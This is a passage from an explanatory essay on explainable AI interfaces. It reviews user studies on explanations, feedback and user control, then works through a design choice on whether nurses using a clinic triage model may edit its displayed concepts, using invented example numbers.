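For *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues ran two experiments with 180 people each. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had labeled as hockey or baseball. Half saw the three words that most influenced each label. Some participants could give no feedback, some could correct the label, and some could suggest better words. The table shows how many people agreed they would feel frustrated using the weaker classifier, which was about 76% accurate.

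| | No feedback | Could correct labels | Could suggest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

People who saw explanations but could not give feedback were the most frustrated. The results don't show that explanations create a special need for feedback, because suggesting words reduced frustration by about 25 points with or without an explanation, and the interaction was not significant. Even with the fullest kind of feedback, people who saw explanations were about as frustrated as people who had neither explanations nor feedback. The explanations frustrated people mainly because they exposed a poor model. With a classifier that was right 94% of the time, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration.

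Almost everyone in both experiments wanted to be able to give feedback, but many misunderstood what would happen to it. In the first experiment, 53% of people who gave no feedback still expected the model to correct a label it had previously got wrong. This matters for editable concepts because an edit changes only the current prediction. Someone who has to correct the same missed attachment every morning will feel ignored. Developers should either state in the interface that an edit applies only to the current case, or save the edits and use them to improve the model.

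Saved feedback can make a model more accurate. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied each person's feedback to the weaker classifier, corrected labels raised its accuracy by an average of 7.1 points and suggested words by an average of 9.7 points. This classifier had been trained on only 16 emails, so it had far more room to improve than most systems in use.

Control can also make people more willing to use a system. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which people chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts were better as a result. This held even when they could make only small changes, so people seem to want some control but not necessarily a lot.

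These studies support editable concepts less than they may appear to, because people in them adjusted the algorithm's answer rather than its reasons. People using a decision aid can usually reject its label, so they already have that kind of control with a static display. If an organisation adds concept controls to encourage people to use a system, a few may be enough.

Letting people look more closely at the evidence, without changing anything, may have some benefits. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that lets clinicians inspect each risk factor and see how it has changed over time. The 16 clinicians reported less mental workload and more confidence with it, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as before. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a doubtful benefit in medicine.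 Senior clinicians explored the evidence more than junior ones, often to challenge the AI's reasoning. The study had no static version of the display, so it doesn't show how much the interaction contributed.

### A worked choice for a triage tool

Suppose a clinic wants to use a model to sort patients' written requests into "same day" and "routine". The model detects eight concepts in each request and assigns a label, which a nurse sees before making the final decision. The clinic has to choose whether the nurse can edit the displayed concepts or only read them.

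Designing the interface can begin with a test that doesn't require nurses. Developers give the task predictor the true value of every concept for a set of past requests and count how many labels it still gets wrong. True values corrected all of the sparrow model's mistakes but few of the email model's.

The next table compares two versions of the tool, using invented numbers for 1,000 requests. One uses vague concepts, such as a worried tone. The other uses concepts that a nurse can check by reading the request, such as chest pain or a three-day fever. In the calculation, nurses correct half of the fixable mistakes, and with a static display they would have rejected half of those labels anyway. Both assumptions roughly match the sparrow results.

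| Per 1,000 requests | Vague concepts | Checkable concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong labels that perfect corrections would fix | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong labels that nurses fix by editing | 10 | 40 |
| Of these, labels they would have accepted with a static display | 5 | 20 |
| Right decisions lost through mistaken edits | 5 | 5 |
| Net gain in right decisions from editing | 0 | 15 |

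A static display is enough when the concepts are vague. Editing would take time without helping, and it might do harm, because nurses who disagree about what a concept means would probably make more mistaken edits. The clinic would do better to improve the concepts before adding editing controls.

With checkable concepts, editing produces 15 more right decisions per 1,000 requests, but checking takes time. If nurses checked all eight concepts on every request and took as long as the online workers did with eight concepts, 1,000 requests would take almost five hours, or about 19 minutes for each extra right decision. If the tool prompted nurses to check only when reversing a doubtful concept would change the label, and this happened with 150 requests, the checks would take about 43 minutes. Even if those requests accounted for only 10 of the 15 extra right decisions, each would require less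 than five minutes of checking time.

I would therefore give nurses a read-only view by default, showing the label, the eight concepts, and marks on any concepts that could change the label. Editing controls would appear when a marked concept is doubtful or when a nurse asks for them, beside a note that edits affect only the current request.

Treating an urgent request as routine is also the more harmful mistake, since a patient with chest pain could die, while the opposite mistake wastes an appointment. The tool could immediately accept edits that make a request more urgent, but ask the nurse to reread the request before accepting an edit that makes it less urgent. This would help prevent a busy nurse from wrongly switching off a concept because they already expect the problem to be minor.

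The clinic should still run a trial that randomly assigns nurses to the static or editable display, because plausible designs often fail. Among the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to help people rely on AI appropriately worked in seven, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so the results are a poor guide to how experienced nurses would behave.
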